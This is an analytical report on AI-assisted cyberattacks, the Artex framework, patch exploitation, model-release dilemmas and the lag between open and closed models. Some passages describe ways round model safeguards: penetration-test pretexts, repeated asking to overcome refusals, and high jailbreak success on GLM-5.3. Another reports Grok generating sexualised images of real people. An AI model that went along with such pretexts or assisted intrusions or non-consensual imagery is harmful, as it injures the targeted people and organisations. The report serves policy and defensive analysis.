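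Officials became more worried during the autumn but published few numbers. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that the NCSC's annual review of 3 November warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, but that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws software makers were finding. Three weeks later the agency described a rise that had begun in September. The two statements may be about different things, since an attacker who uses a forgotten password adds to the attack count without exploiting a newly found flaw. The evidence may also have taken a few weeks to reach the agency.

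On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described Artex as an example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. (The US government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI.) Earlier that week the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). Neither agency said how many attacks there had been.

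In mid-November, within a few days of the FBI's first alert, outages hit Microsoft's office software, American air traffic and several large banks. These outages may have had nothing to do with AI. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking them to Artex, and officials traced several to ordinary technical problems.

### Why the forums showed little of this in July

The forum members Hughes and colleagues studied had shown almost no sign of hacking better with AI by 10 July 2026. Artex was probably released about three weeks later, so the study could not have covered its use. But Artex's release date alone doesn't explain why forum members had gained so little from the frameworks already online.

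One possible reason is that Artex made hacking with AI easy enough for people like them. Forum members had complained that they could not tell whether a model's code was any good and that jailbreaks soon stopped working. A framework removes much of the difficulty of judging code, because the agent runs it, checks whether it worked and tries again. A cheap model that complies when users say they are running a penetration test removes most of the jailbreak problem. If this is right, the obstacles of early 2026 were real, but a well-packaged free tool was enough to overcome some of them.

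The autumn attackers may also be different people from the forum users. State-backed groups don't discuss their operations on open forums. The interface was in Chinese on 80% of the Artex consoles whose language the researchers could determine. Their operators may not speak Chinese, but any who do may exchange advice in groups that the forum researchers never saw.

Better detection of AI use could account for some of the reported rise. The FBI says that traffic from Artex may include the word "artex", so investigators can sometimes identify the tool from the traffic. In 2025, they had no comparable way to tell that an intruder had asked a chatbot for help. But better detection of AI use can't explain Japan's figures, which count breaches whether or not anyone suspects AI.

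Forum posts from after September would help to decide between these explanations. Hughes and colleagues argued that effective hacking methods soon appear for sale. If ordinary criminals have learned to use the frameworks, some of them should now be selling guides, preconfigured copies or their services as operators. The FBI mentions a commercial version called Artex Pro, but its buyers could be legitimate testers. For now, easier tools and cheaper models together seem the most likely main cause, because they fit both the timing and forum members' earlier complaints.

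### The dispute over publishing offensive tools

Supporters of publication argue that defenders need realistic tests. A hospital cannot find out whether its staff would notice an intruder unless someone imitates one, and few hospitals could write the software for that themselves. Public tools also give security companies something to study, which makes attackers who use them easier to recognise than attackers with private tools. Every copy of Artex, for example, displays the same small icon, which is how the researchers counted the consoles.

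Critics reply that publication saves attackers the work of developing tools themselves. Attackers can also use a new tool sooner. A criminal can start on the day of the release, while a red team first needs the owner's permission, an agreed list of targets and a plan in case something breaks. This fits the fewer-constraints argument better than most cases do, but the main constraints on the red team are the law against unauthorised access and the fear of causing an outage, and privacy rules matter much less.

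The benefit of studying a public tool may also be short-lived. The Hacker News reports that the security company ReversingLabs analysed 184 copies from 11 versions of Artex and found that the agents replaced blocked internet addresses within minutes. Defenders will probably do better to look for these agents' general behaviour, such as rapid retries after every failure, than to block a list of addresses.

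The harm a single publication adds depends on whether attackers can get similar tools elsewhere. Shaun Williams of the security company SentinelOne told Martin that the important point was the wide availability of tools like Artex, not Artex itself. The NCSC's list has six frameworks, so withdrawing one would probably change little. Withholding the first one that was easy to use might have mattered more, although someone else might have published a similar tool soon afterwards. The decision to publish therefore matters most before a tool has close competitors, which is also when its author knows least about who will use it.

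*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, which dates from February 2026, proposes building even better offensive agents while keeping them away from the public. It argues that refusals and filters cannot stop attackers who control an open-weight model, so defenders need to know what such attackers will be able to do. It makes three proposals:

- Researchers should build tests that cover every stage of an attack.
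- They should train agents specifically to find flaws, instead of giving general models a fixed set of steps.
- They should confine the strongest agents to closely monitored replicas of real networks, and release only defensive agents that learn from the results.

These proposals would give defenders realistic tests without giving attackers a finished tool. They would help large organisations most, because a small company has neither a replica of its network nor the staff to run one. They also depend on nobody leaking the agents. The paper acknowledges that limiting expert hacking agents to responsible users would be very hard, and suggests controlling who can access the dangerous abilities instead of relying on the model to refuse harmful requests.

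The autumn attacks support the paper's prediction that criminals would adopt AI agents despite their unreliability and use them more as models became cheaper and better. They give less support to the paper's proposed remedy, because the victims' weaknesses were mostly well known already.

### What attackers learn from a patch

An attacker can compare a program before and after a patch to see what changed, which often points to the flaw. The attacker can then write an exploit for computers that don't yet have the patch. Withholding patches would leave everyone exposed to anyone who found the flaw independently, so software makers have to publish them and hope users install them in time.

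*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a race in which defenders have more steps to complete than attackers. The software maker has to find the flaw, then write, test and release a patch, which users then have to install. An attacker only has to find the flaw and make an exploit work, and can skip the search by studying the patch. The defenders' extra steps come from the need to keep systems running, not from privacy law.

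Responsible disclosure is the usual way to give defenders a head start. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software maker privately and waits, typically for 90 days, before publishing the details. Landolt and colleagues point out that this works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the software maker can patch it before attackers find it independently, and turning the patch into an exploit takes attackers long enough for users to update. AI threatens all three conditions, because many people can now run agents that search for flaws and study patches.

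### How quickly attackers exploit a flaw

Time to exploitation usually means the number of days from the release of a patch, or the public disclosure of a flaw, to the first known attack that uses the flaw. The number is negative if the attack comes first. Averages leave out flaws that nobody exploits, which are the large majority, so an average of five days doesn't mean that attackers will exploit a typical flaw within a week.

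Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, calculated the average time between a patch's release and the first attack on the flaw it fixes. The average was 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 44 for 2020 and early 2021, 32 for 2021 and 2022, and five for 2023, though including extreme cases raises the 2023 figure to 47. Attackers exploited 97 of the 138 flaws in the 2023 data before a patch existed, so the first attackers could not have learned about those flaws from the patch. Most of the decline came before AI agents could do this kind of work, so AI cannot be its main cause.

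AI may now be shortening the time it takes to turn a patch into a working exploit. Landolt and colleagues write that this has fallen from days or weeks to hours. The attack may come later, because the attacker still has to find targets and have a reason to attack them. But defenders can no longer count on the exploit taking long to write.

Organisations install patches much more slowly than that. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days after patches became available to fix half of the flaws that attackers were already known to be using.

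### When faster exploits matter most

A calculation with invented numbers shows who loses most from faster exploits. Suppose an organisation patches its computers at a steady pace and finishes after *D* days, and that attackers have a working exploit *e* days after the patch comes out. If *e* is less than *D*, the average computer is exposed to the exploit for

(*D* − *e*)² / 2*D* days.

If the organisation finishes before the exploit is ready, the exposure is zero.

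| Time to patch every computer | Average exposure if the exploit takes 10 days | Average exposure if it takes 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 20.8 days | 29.8 days |
| 14 days | 0.6 days | 6.8 days |
| 3 days | none | 1.3 days |

The organisation that takes 60 days to finish patching was already badly exposed, and faster exploits increase its exposure by less than half. The one that finishes in 14 days was almost safe, but its exposure rises about twelvefold, so it loses most of the protection that reasonably careful patching gave it. The slower organisation still has the most to gain from improving. Even with the faster exploit, finishing in 14 days would cut its exposure from 29.8 days to 6.8.

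The calculation treats every computer as equally attractive and assumes that attackers never stop trying. A real security team can do better by first patching the computers that outsiders can reach over the internet. But agentic frameworks make it more dangerous to postpone patching the rest. The FBI found that Artex was good at breaking into neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old employee applications, which a busy team might leave until last.

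### Too many patches

AI also gives defenders more patches to install. The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI finds more flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. By November, some large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had in one month patched more than a thousand flaws in its core.

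Publishing more patches helps organisations that update automatically, because each patch closes a hole that an attacker might have found. It can hurt organisations that test and approve every update by hand, because more patches wait to be installed and attackers can study each one. The NCSC's annual review says that even state-sponsored hackers often got in because organisations had not installed available patches in time.

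The NCSC advises organisations to use automatic updates and "hot patching", which repairs a program without stopping it, where they can, and to rank updates by risk where they can't. Automatic updates can also cause outages, as CrowdStrike's did, so a power station may still be right to test a patch before installing it, even if an office can install the same patch overnight.

Some systems cannot get a patch. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* quotes the agency's advice that owners must replace products their makers no longer support, or get them back under support, especially if outsiders can reach the products over the internet. If a newer version has the same flaw, attackers may learn from its patch how to break into the old version, which will never get the repair.

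## Does the least careful supplier decide when attackers get a capability?

Attackers rarely train their own AI models. The people who broke into networks with Artex connected it to companies' models, and people who make abuse images at home run generators that others trained. So what attackers can do depends partly on their suppliers' scruples. If nine companies refuse to offer a capability but a tenth offers it, attackers can still get it.

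### Face search

Face-search software uses a photo of a stranger to find other photos of the same person. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, so that two photos of one person give similar lists. The software then searches a database for the lists closest to the new one. If a match comes from a social media profile or a company website, the searcher often learns the stranger's name.

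In 2011 Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said the company had built facial recognition technology but held it back because people could use it in very bad ways. Facebook's engineers later tried something similar internally, and Facebook didn't release it to the public either.

In January 2020 the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill revealed that a small start-up, Clearview AI, had built the kind of facial recognition tool that large firms had withheld. Clearview had scraped (automatically copied) more than three billion photos from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and many other websites, although several of them prohibit this. One of its engineers derived the matching algorithm from academic papers. The company said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using the product in the previous year.

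About eight years passed between Schmidt's remark and Clearview's spread among police forces. The large firms' restraint can explain only part of that delay, because face recognition was also much less accurate in 2011. By the time it worked well, the research and the photos were public, and a company with a few engineers could build a system without Google's help.

Some face-search suppliers were less careful than Clearview, which sold mainly to police, although some of its investors and their friends had the app too. In 2016 the Russian service FindFace let anyone search the social network VKontakte by face, and some users identified and harassed women who had appeared in pornography. PimEyes, a website that searches the open web by face, sells subscriptions to the public, so a stalker would have more use for it than for Clearview.

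Privacy law did affect Clearview, but only after the company had built its database, and it restricted who could buy access more than it limited the capability. A 2022 settlement under Illinois's biometric privacy law stopped Clearview from selling access to most private businesses in the United States. Several European regulators fined the company, including the Dutch one, which imposed €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no customers or offices in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

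### Sexual images from a mass-market product

Software for making fake nude images had existed for several years before X's chatbot, Grok, began producing sexualised pictures of real people in large numbers in the last days of 2025. Users could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to undress her down to a bikini, and the result appeared publicly under her post. Hughes and colleagues point out that Grok's makers had promoted it as allowing sexual content with very few restrictions.

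The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times's more conservative estimate was 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. At the $1 per image that one forum member charged in 2023, three million images would have cost $3 million.

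Earlier services already had many users. In 2020 the security company Sensity found that users of one bot on the messaging app Telegram, which had free and paid versions, had publicly shared fake nudes of about 105,000 women in roughly a year. The analysis company Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 such services in September 2023 alone. Grok averaged around 270,000 images a day, so it passed the Telegram bot's yearly total in less than a day. But this comparison overstates the difference, because the Telegram figure covers only nudes that users shared, while the estimate for Grok includes people in swimwear and doesn't establish who had consented.

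X could reverse its decision because it ran the model itself. It first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, and in mid-January 2026 it said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters could still get Grok to produce some of these images afterwards. Nobody could have imposed even this partial fix on an image generator people had already downloaded.

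A careless supplier can therefore increase misuse of a capability without being the first to offer it. Determined people had been able to make fake nudes since 2019. Grok added millions of images because it brought the capability to people who would not have searched for a Telegram bot or paid a stranger on a forum.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why a group can take a harmful step that most of its members oppose, even if they all mean well. Each member can act alone, the action affects everyone, and each member acts if their own estimate of its value is positive. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the most optimistic member decides for the group. The larger the group is, the more optimistic that member is likely to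 be.

Nuclear physicists had this problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish findings that could help someone build an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and Szilard and Enrico Fermi then published their own results.

The arithmetic is simple. If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of releasing something, each holds back with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one releases it is

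1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If ten developers each independently have a 10% chance of releasing a capability, the chance that at least one releases it is about 65%. To lower that to 10%, each developer's chance would have to be about 1%.

Real developers' decisions are correlated because developers read the same research, hire from one another and sometimes face the same government. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be strict, giving each developer a 2% chance of releasing, or permissive, giving each an 18% chance. The average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one releases falls to 52%. If all ten always made the same decision, that chance would be 10%.

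Dependence between developers' decisions can also make a release more likely. When large firms stay out of a market, a smaller one has more reason to enter it, as Clearview did. If exactly one of the ten developers always released the capability, a release would be certain, even though each developer's own chance was still 10%. The chance of a release can therefore be higher or lower than 65%.

Developers also differ in how careful they are. If nine have a 1% chance of releasing and the tenth has a 90% chance, the average is about the same as before, but the chance that at least one releases rises to 91%. Persuading the tenth to hold back for certain would cut that chance to about 9%, whereas persuading one of the careful nine would hardly change it. This is the strongest argument that the least careful supplier decides when attackers get a capability.

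Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should lean towards what the group would decide, for instance by talking to one another first or deferring to a majority. This works better among scientists who share an aim than among companies that profit from going first. Bostrom and his co-authors also describe the reverse problem, in which any member can block an action, so too little happens. The most optimistic member may also be right. An open model that helps attackers also helps defenders, so releasing it isn't necessarily a mistake, even if most developers would refuse to.

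### The first careless supplier able to build it

The formula also assumes that every developer can build the capability. If only three of the ten can, and each has a 10% chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one does is 27%. If 20 developers can build it, that chance rises to 88%. As with hacking frameworks, a developer's decision not to release a capability matters most while few others could release it.

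For defenders, the date matters as well as the probability. Attackers get a capability on the earliest date when some developer has both built it and stopped keeping it from them. The months in this example are invented:

| Developer | Builds it in month | Keeps it from attackers for | Attackers could get it in month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 24 months | 24 |
| B | 3 | 9 months | 12 |
| C | 6 | no time | 6 |
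| D | 20 | no time | 20 |

Attackers get the capability when the first supplier's model gets out, and that supplier need not be the least careful. C and D are equally careless, but only C affects the date. If C became as careful as B and also waited nine months, attackers would get the capability from B in month 12. If A guarded its model for twice as long, the date would not change.

A careful developer can still affect when attackers get the capability by making it easier or harder for C to catch up. If C can catch up by month 6 only because it learns from A's model, A could delay the spread by protecting that model better.

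### Ways around a restriction

An open-weight release is the most direct way for attackers to get a substitute for a restricted model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. By September a Chinese company, Z.ai, had published GLM-5.3, which is also strong at building exploits. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models.

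The researchers published this through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so one would expect a comparison that favours Claude. But other testers have had similar experiences with open models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task and that the testers got round this by asking again a few times.

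Resold or stolen access gives attackers the restricted model itself, so their supplier may be the most careful developer. But the provider can still refuse requests and close the account, so attackers cannot rely on keeping access.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude. A copier can't collect exploits from a model that refuses to write them, but training on its answers about programming and planning probably improves the copy's hacking too. Distillation would let a careless developer benefit from a careful one's work, although the copier still needs a good model to start with.

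Someone who steals a model's weights can run the whole model without anyone monitoring its use. A 2024 study by the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to attempt such a theft. A customer's employees can also leak a model. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model. Releasing a model to defenders first increases the number of people who could leak it if they receive the weights, but not if they only use the model on its developer's servers. A spy agency that stole a model might keep it to itself, in which case ordinary criminals would gain nothing.

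Foreign competitors limit what any one government can achieve. An American rule can bind Anthropic and OpenAI, but not Z.ai in Beijing. American policy may also leave out open models. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed frontier models but reportedly no open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

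Developers who publish weights may not think of themselves as careless. AISI lists good reasons for using open models, such as keeping data private, adapting a model to a task and doing safety research that requires the weights. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can protect against millions more. Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer. This is another version of the argument that attackers have fewer constraints, but withholding a model does not shorten the hospital's delay.

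### How far open models trail

The best open AI models trailed closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, according to Edwards and Emberson (2026), *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. They compared models on an index of general ability that Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, builds from many benchmarks. For each day, they took the best open model available and measured how long ago closed models were last at its level. They counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. The average lag was six months if the open model had to score higher than the closed one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings, gives an earlier average of about three months. Mozilla also put Chinese open models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's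 *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Hacking tests mostly show a longer lag. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or taking a program apart to see how it works. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

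Other researchers have found similar gaps. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* covers a Lyptus Research study that used 291 tasks. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a version of Epoch AI's index restricted to computer security for GLM-5.3.

| Measured by | Ability | Period or model | Lag of open models |
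|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Models up to early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

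These rows measure the lag between closed and open models in different ways, so they don't show a precise trend. Suppose a closed model comes out in January, a better one overtakes it in April, and an open model matches the January one in July. AISI would count from January and get six months. Edwards and Emberson would count from April, when the January model stopped being the frontier, and get three months in July, four in August and so on until a better open model appears.

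Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks to compare models from different periods, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once the best closed models answer nearly everything on an old test correctly, an open model can catch up on that test while falling further behind on harder work.

Measuring the lag in months also leaves out how much ability changes in that time. Lyptus Research measured the tasks models could complete by how long they would take a human expert, and found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. An open model that trailed by 5.7 months could therefore handle tasks about half as long as the leading model could.

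### The hardest test so far

On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that produces valuable commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the range has strong security controls and no route planted for a model to find. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from earlier in the year, never solved it.

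KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and that its median cost was $168. It also reports that AISI had spent five months building the range, and that the models solved it the first time anyone used it.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the intrusion, the network was smaller than most companies' networks, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that public users face. The same day, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reassess their risks. The NCSC thought the latest models could perhaps break into some British company networks, particularly those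 that don't meet its basic standards, but it did not think the result proved that AI could reliably defeat any well-protected organisation.

No open model has matched this. The closest is probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026 and published as open weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with some modern defences. On one of them, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. Neither model completed Zero Energy.

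*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. AISI concluded that the gap between open models and the leading ones had broadly held, while the level of capability available to everyone had risen. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November, so if open models stay four to seven months behind, one of them should match it between March and June 2027. The NCSC also expects open models to reach comparable capability during 2027. Both forecasts assume that someone with a strong enough model will keep publishing the weights.

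### From test scores to real attacks

Open models may be further behind in practice than their scores suggest. Edwards and Emberson point out that they tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. In an extreme case, DeepSeek's R1 caused great excitement in January 2025, but Cloutier and colleagues believe nobody used it for economically valuable work. Closed developers also hold back some of their strongest models, so the true frontier may be ahead of the one researchers measure.

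Attackers then have to run the model, and those who use a home computer for secrecy instead of renting servers have to wait longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

Attackers' lack of skill and tools causes further delay. AISI's testers know how to set up a model for an attack, but most criminals had to wait for someone to package that knowledge in a framework such as Artex. GLM-5.3 was available in late August 2026, but attacks had only just begun to rise a month later.

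Other factors shorten the lag in practice. AISI didn't try to get the best performance from the open models, and an attacker with one particular goal might. Open models are also cheaper to run. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could try DeepSeek's model about 70 times, which helps if the failures are independent but not if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

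Letting a model process more text on each attempt can also make up for some of the difference. When Lyptus Research let GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) instead of two million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That gain equals about ten months of progress at the trend the researchers measured. If open models respond similarly, a patient attacker who gives an older open model more tokens could match a newer closed model limited to fewer, though a defender could raise the closed model's limit as well.

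Open models have also begun to produce exploits for real software. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave the open model GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into exploits that needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each.

How much the months-long lag between closed and open models protects someone depends on their defences. A scammer doesn't need a frontier model to write a persuasive email, since downloadable models could already do that by the time of the German phishing experiment. An intruder doesn't need one either if the target has left an old password exposed. The lag mainly protects organisations whose networks are too hard for today's open models to break into, but not too hard for GPT-6.2 Astra.

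## Does holding a model back delay attackers more than defenders?

A developer that keeps a new model private delays attackers until they can steal it or get something similar, but it also delays most defenders. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argued that this makes everyone less safe. Saxe wrote that skilled attackers can already break into any organisation they want, and that they can use open models that trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Saxe therefore wanted developers to offer their strongest hacking capabilities widely, on their own servers, and to watch for abuse.

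Saxe thought attackers were unlikely to rely heavily on closed models because providers monitor their use. That part of the argument is doubtful, since several of the spies and extortionists described earlier did most of their work with Claude. The rest of the argument depends on how long attackers and defenders each take to find a substitute, and what they do once they have one. Two papers from 2026 model this mathematically, building on older ideas about publishing dangerous knowledge.

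### Would attackers learn it anyway?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. OpenAI had recently delayed the release of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and people on both sides of the dispute were borrowing arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the answer would differ between fields, and listed the factors it depends on.

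How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would otherwise discover the knowledge themselves or learn it from one another, and on whether they can understand and apply it. The same factors matter for defenders, but defenders also need a solution to exist, enough people working on it, and a way to get it to everyone who needs it.

Software makers can usually fix a flaw in a program, often within weeks, by sending out a patch over the internet. There is no such patch for voice imitation. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss criminals who telephoned a company and imitated its chief executive's voice. The trick worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that is hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

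The attackers who gain most from a publication are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this a "Goldilocks zone". An intelligence agency might have made the discovery anyway, and a beginner might not understand the paper. Which attackers fall in the zone depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific idea mostly helps skilled people, while finished code or a trained model helps people with less skill or money. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warned against looking only at the most capable attackers, who are the hardest to delay.

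They also rejected the common excuse for publishing that somebody else soon will. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise ten developers could each release something harmful because each expected the others to. The rule is less helpful to a developer whose competitor has already published the weights, because holding back no longer keeps that capability from anyone who can run the competitor's model.

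### Risk compared with what?

That developer needs to know its model's marginal risk, the harm its release would add to what is already possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for judging the marginal risk of open-weight models:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
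2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They then applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automatically finding software flaws, since attackers already had other tools for this and there was no evidence that they had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people, because open image generators let people without technical skill make pictures of a specific person, and nobody could withdraw the generators.

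The judgement about software flaws is out of date, because attackers now connect open models to hacking frameworks such as Artex. It also depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, which a badly designed restriction could undermine. The six steps are still useful, but Kapoor and colleagues did not offer them as a complete rule for release decisions. The steps don't include weighing the added risk against the benefits of a release, or counting what society loses if the developer holds the model back.

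The result also depends heavily on the baseline to which someone compares the release. Suppose every new open model adds 5% to the risk from the models before it. Each developer could call that a small increase, but after 15 releases the risk would have doubled. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this problem and distinguishes a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

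*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, October 2025) found that the safety policies of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Under such a policy, a company might weaken its safeguards because a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. The least careful company could then lower the standard for all of them.

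The problem is worse for open weights because nobody can withdraw them if the comparison turns out to be wrong. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore warns that comparing each open release only with earlier ones is a slippery slope. Developers have not agreed on a better method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they use many different baselines, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing tools.

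A developer probably needs to compare a model's risks with both those of today's models and those that existed before AI. The first comparison shows whether withholding the model would change much. The second shows how dangerous models as a whole have become, which the first can hide.

### How long each side waits

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats marginal risk as a question about time. It assumes a developer has already built a dual-use model that defenders and two kinds of attackers could use. Sophisticated attackers have the money or skill to look for substitutes if the developer restricts the model, while opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

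Under restriction, sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate λ<sub>S</sub> (lambda) and defenders at a rate λ<sub>D</sub>. "Adequate" means good enough for the task in question, so a model that finds flaws may not be a substitute for one that carries out whole attacks. A rate of λ per year means an average wait of 1/λ years, and the chance of having found a substitute after *t* years is

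1 − e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>

Commey proves that restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders, on average and with earlier time weighted more heavily, if and only if λ<sub>S</sub> is larger than λ<sub>D</sub>. This result covers only access, so attackers could have more time with the capability and still do less harm than they would after a public release.

For illustration, Commey sets λ<sub>S</sub> at 0.95 and λ<sub>D</sub> at 0.70. At these rates, attackers find a substitute first about 58% of the time, so defenders often find one first even though they are slower on average. The table shows where each group would stand after a year. The last column shows how much a public release would raise the group's chance of having the capability by then, if everyone could use the released model immediately.

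| Group | Average wait under restriction | Chance of a substitute within a year | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | about 13 months | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | about 17 months | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | very long | close to 0% | nearly 100 points |

A release helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, because a larger share of defenders would otherwise still be waiting for access. But it helps opportunists most, so whether it does more good than harm depends on what each group does with the model.

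Suppose, using invented numbers, that giving a capability to all defenders would prevent 10 units of harm, while giving it to all sophisticated attackers would cause 6 and giving it to all opportunists would cause 4. After a year, the release would prevent about 5.0 units and cause about 6.3, so the developer should hold the model back. If sophisticated attackers took only three months on average to find a substitute, most of their harm would happen without the release. The release would then add only about 4.1 units of harm, so it would be worthwhile. But nobody can recall released weights, and if that added one more unit of lasting harm, the developer should again hold the model back.

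It is also possible that defenders substitute faster than attackers. If λ<sub>S</sub> were 0.2 and λ<sub>D</sub> were 1.5, for example because attackers had no way to steal the model and most defenders could buy access, a release would add about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' chance as to the defenders'. Even when attackers substitute faster, a release can add more to their side if the capability is much more useful for attack than for defense. In one of Commey's examples, it is five times as useful.

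### Can defenders use a head start in time?

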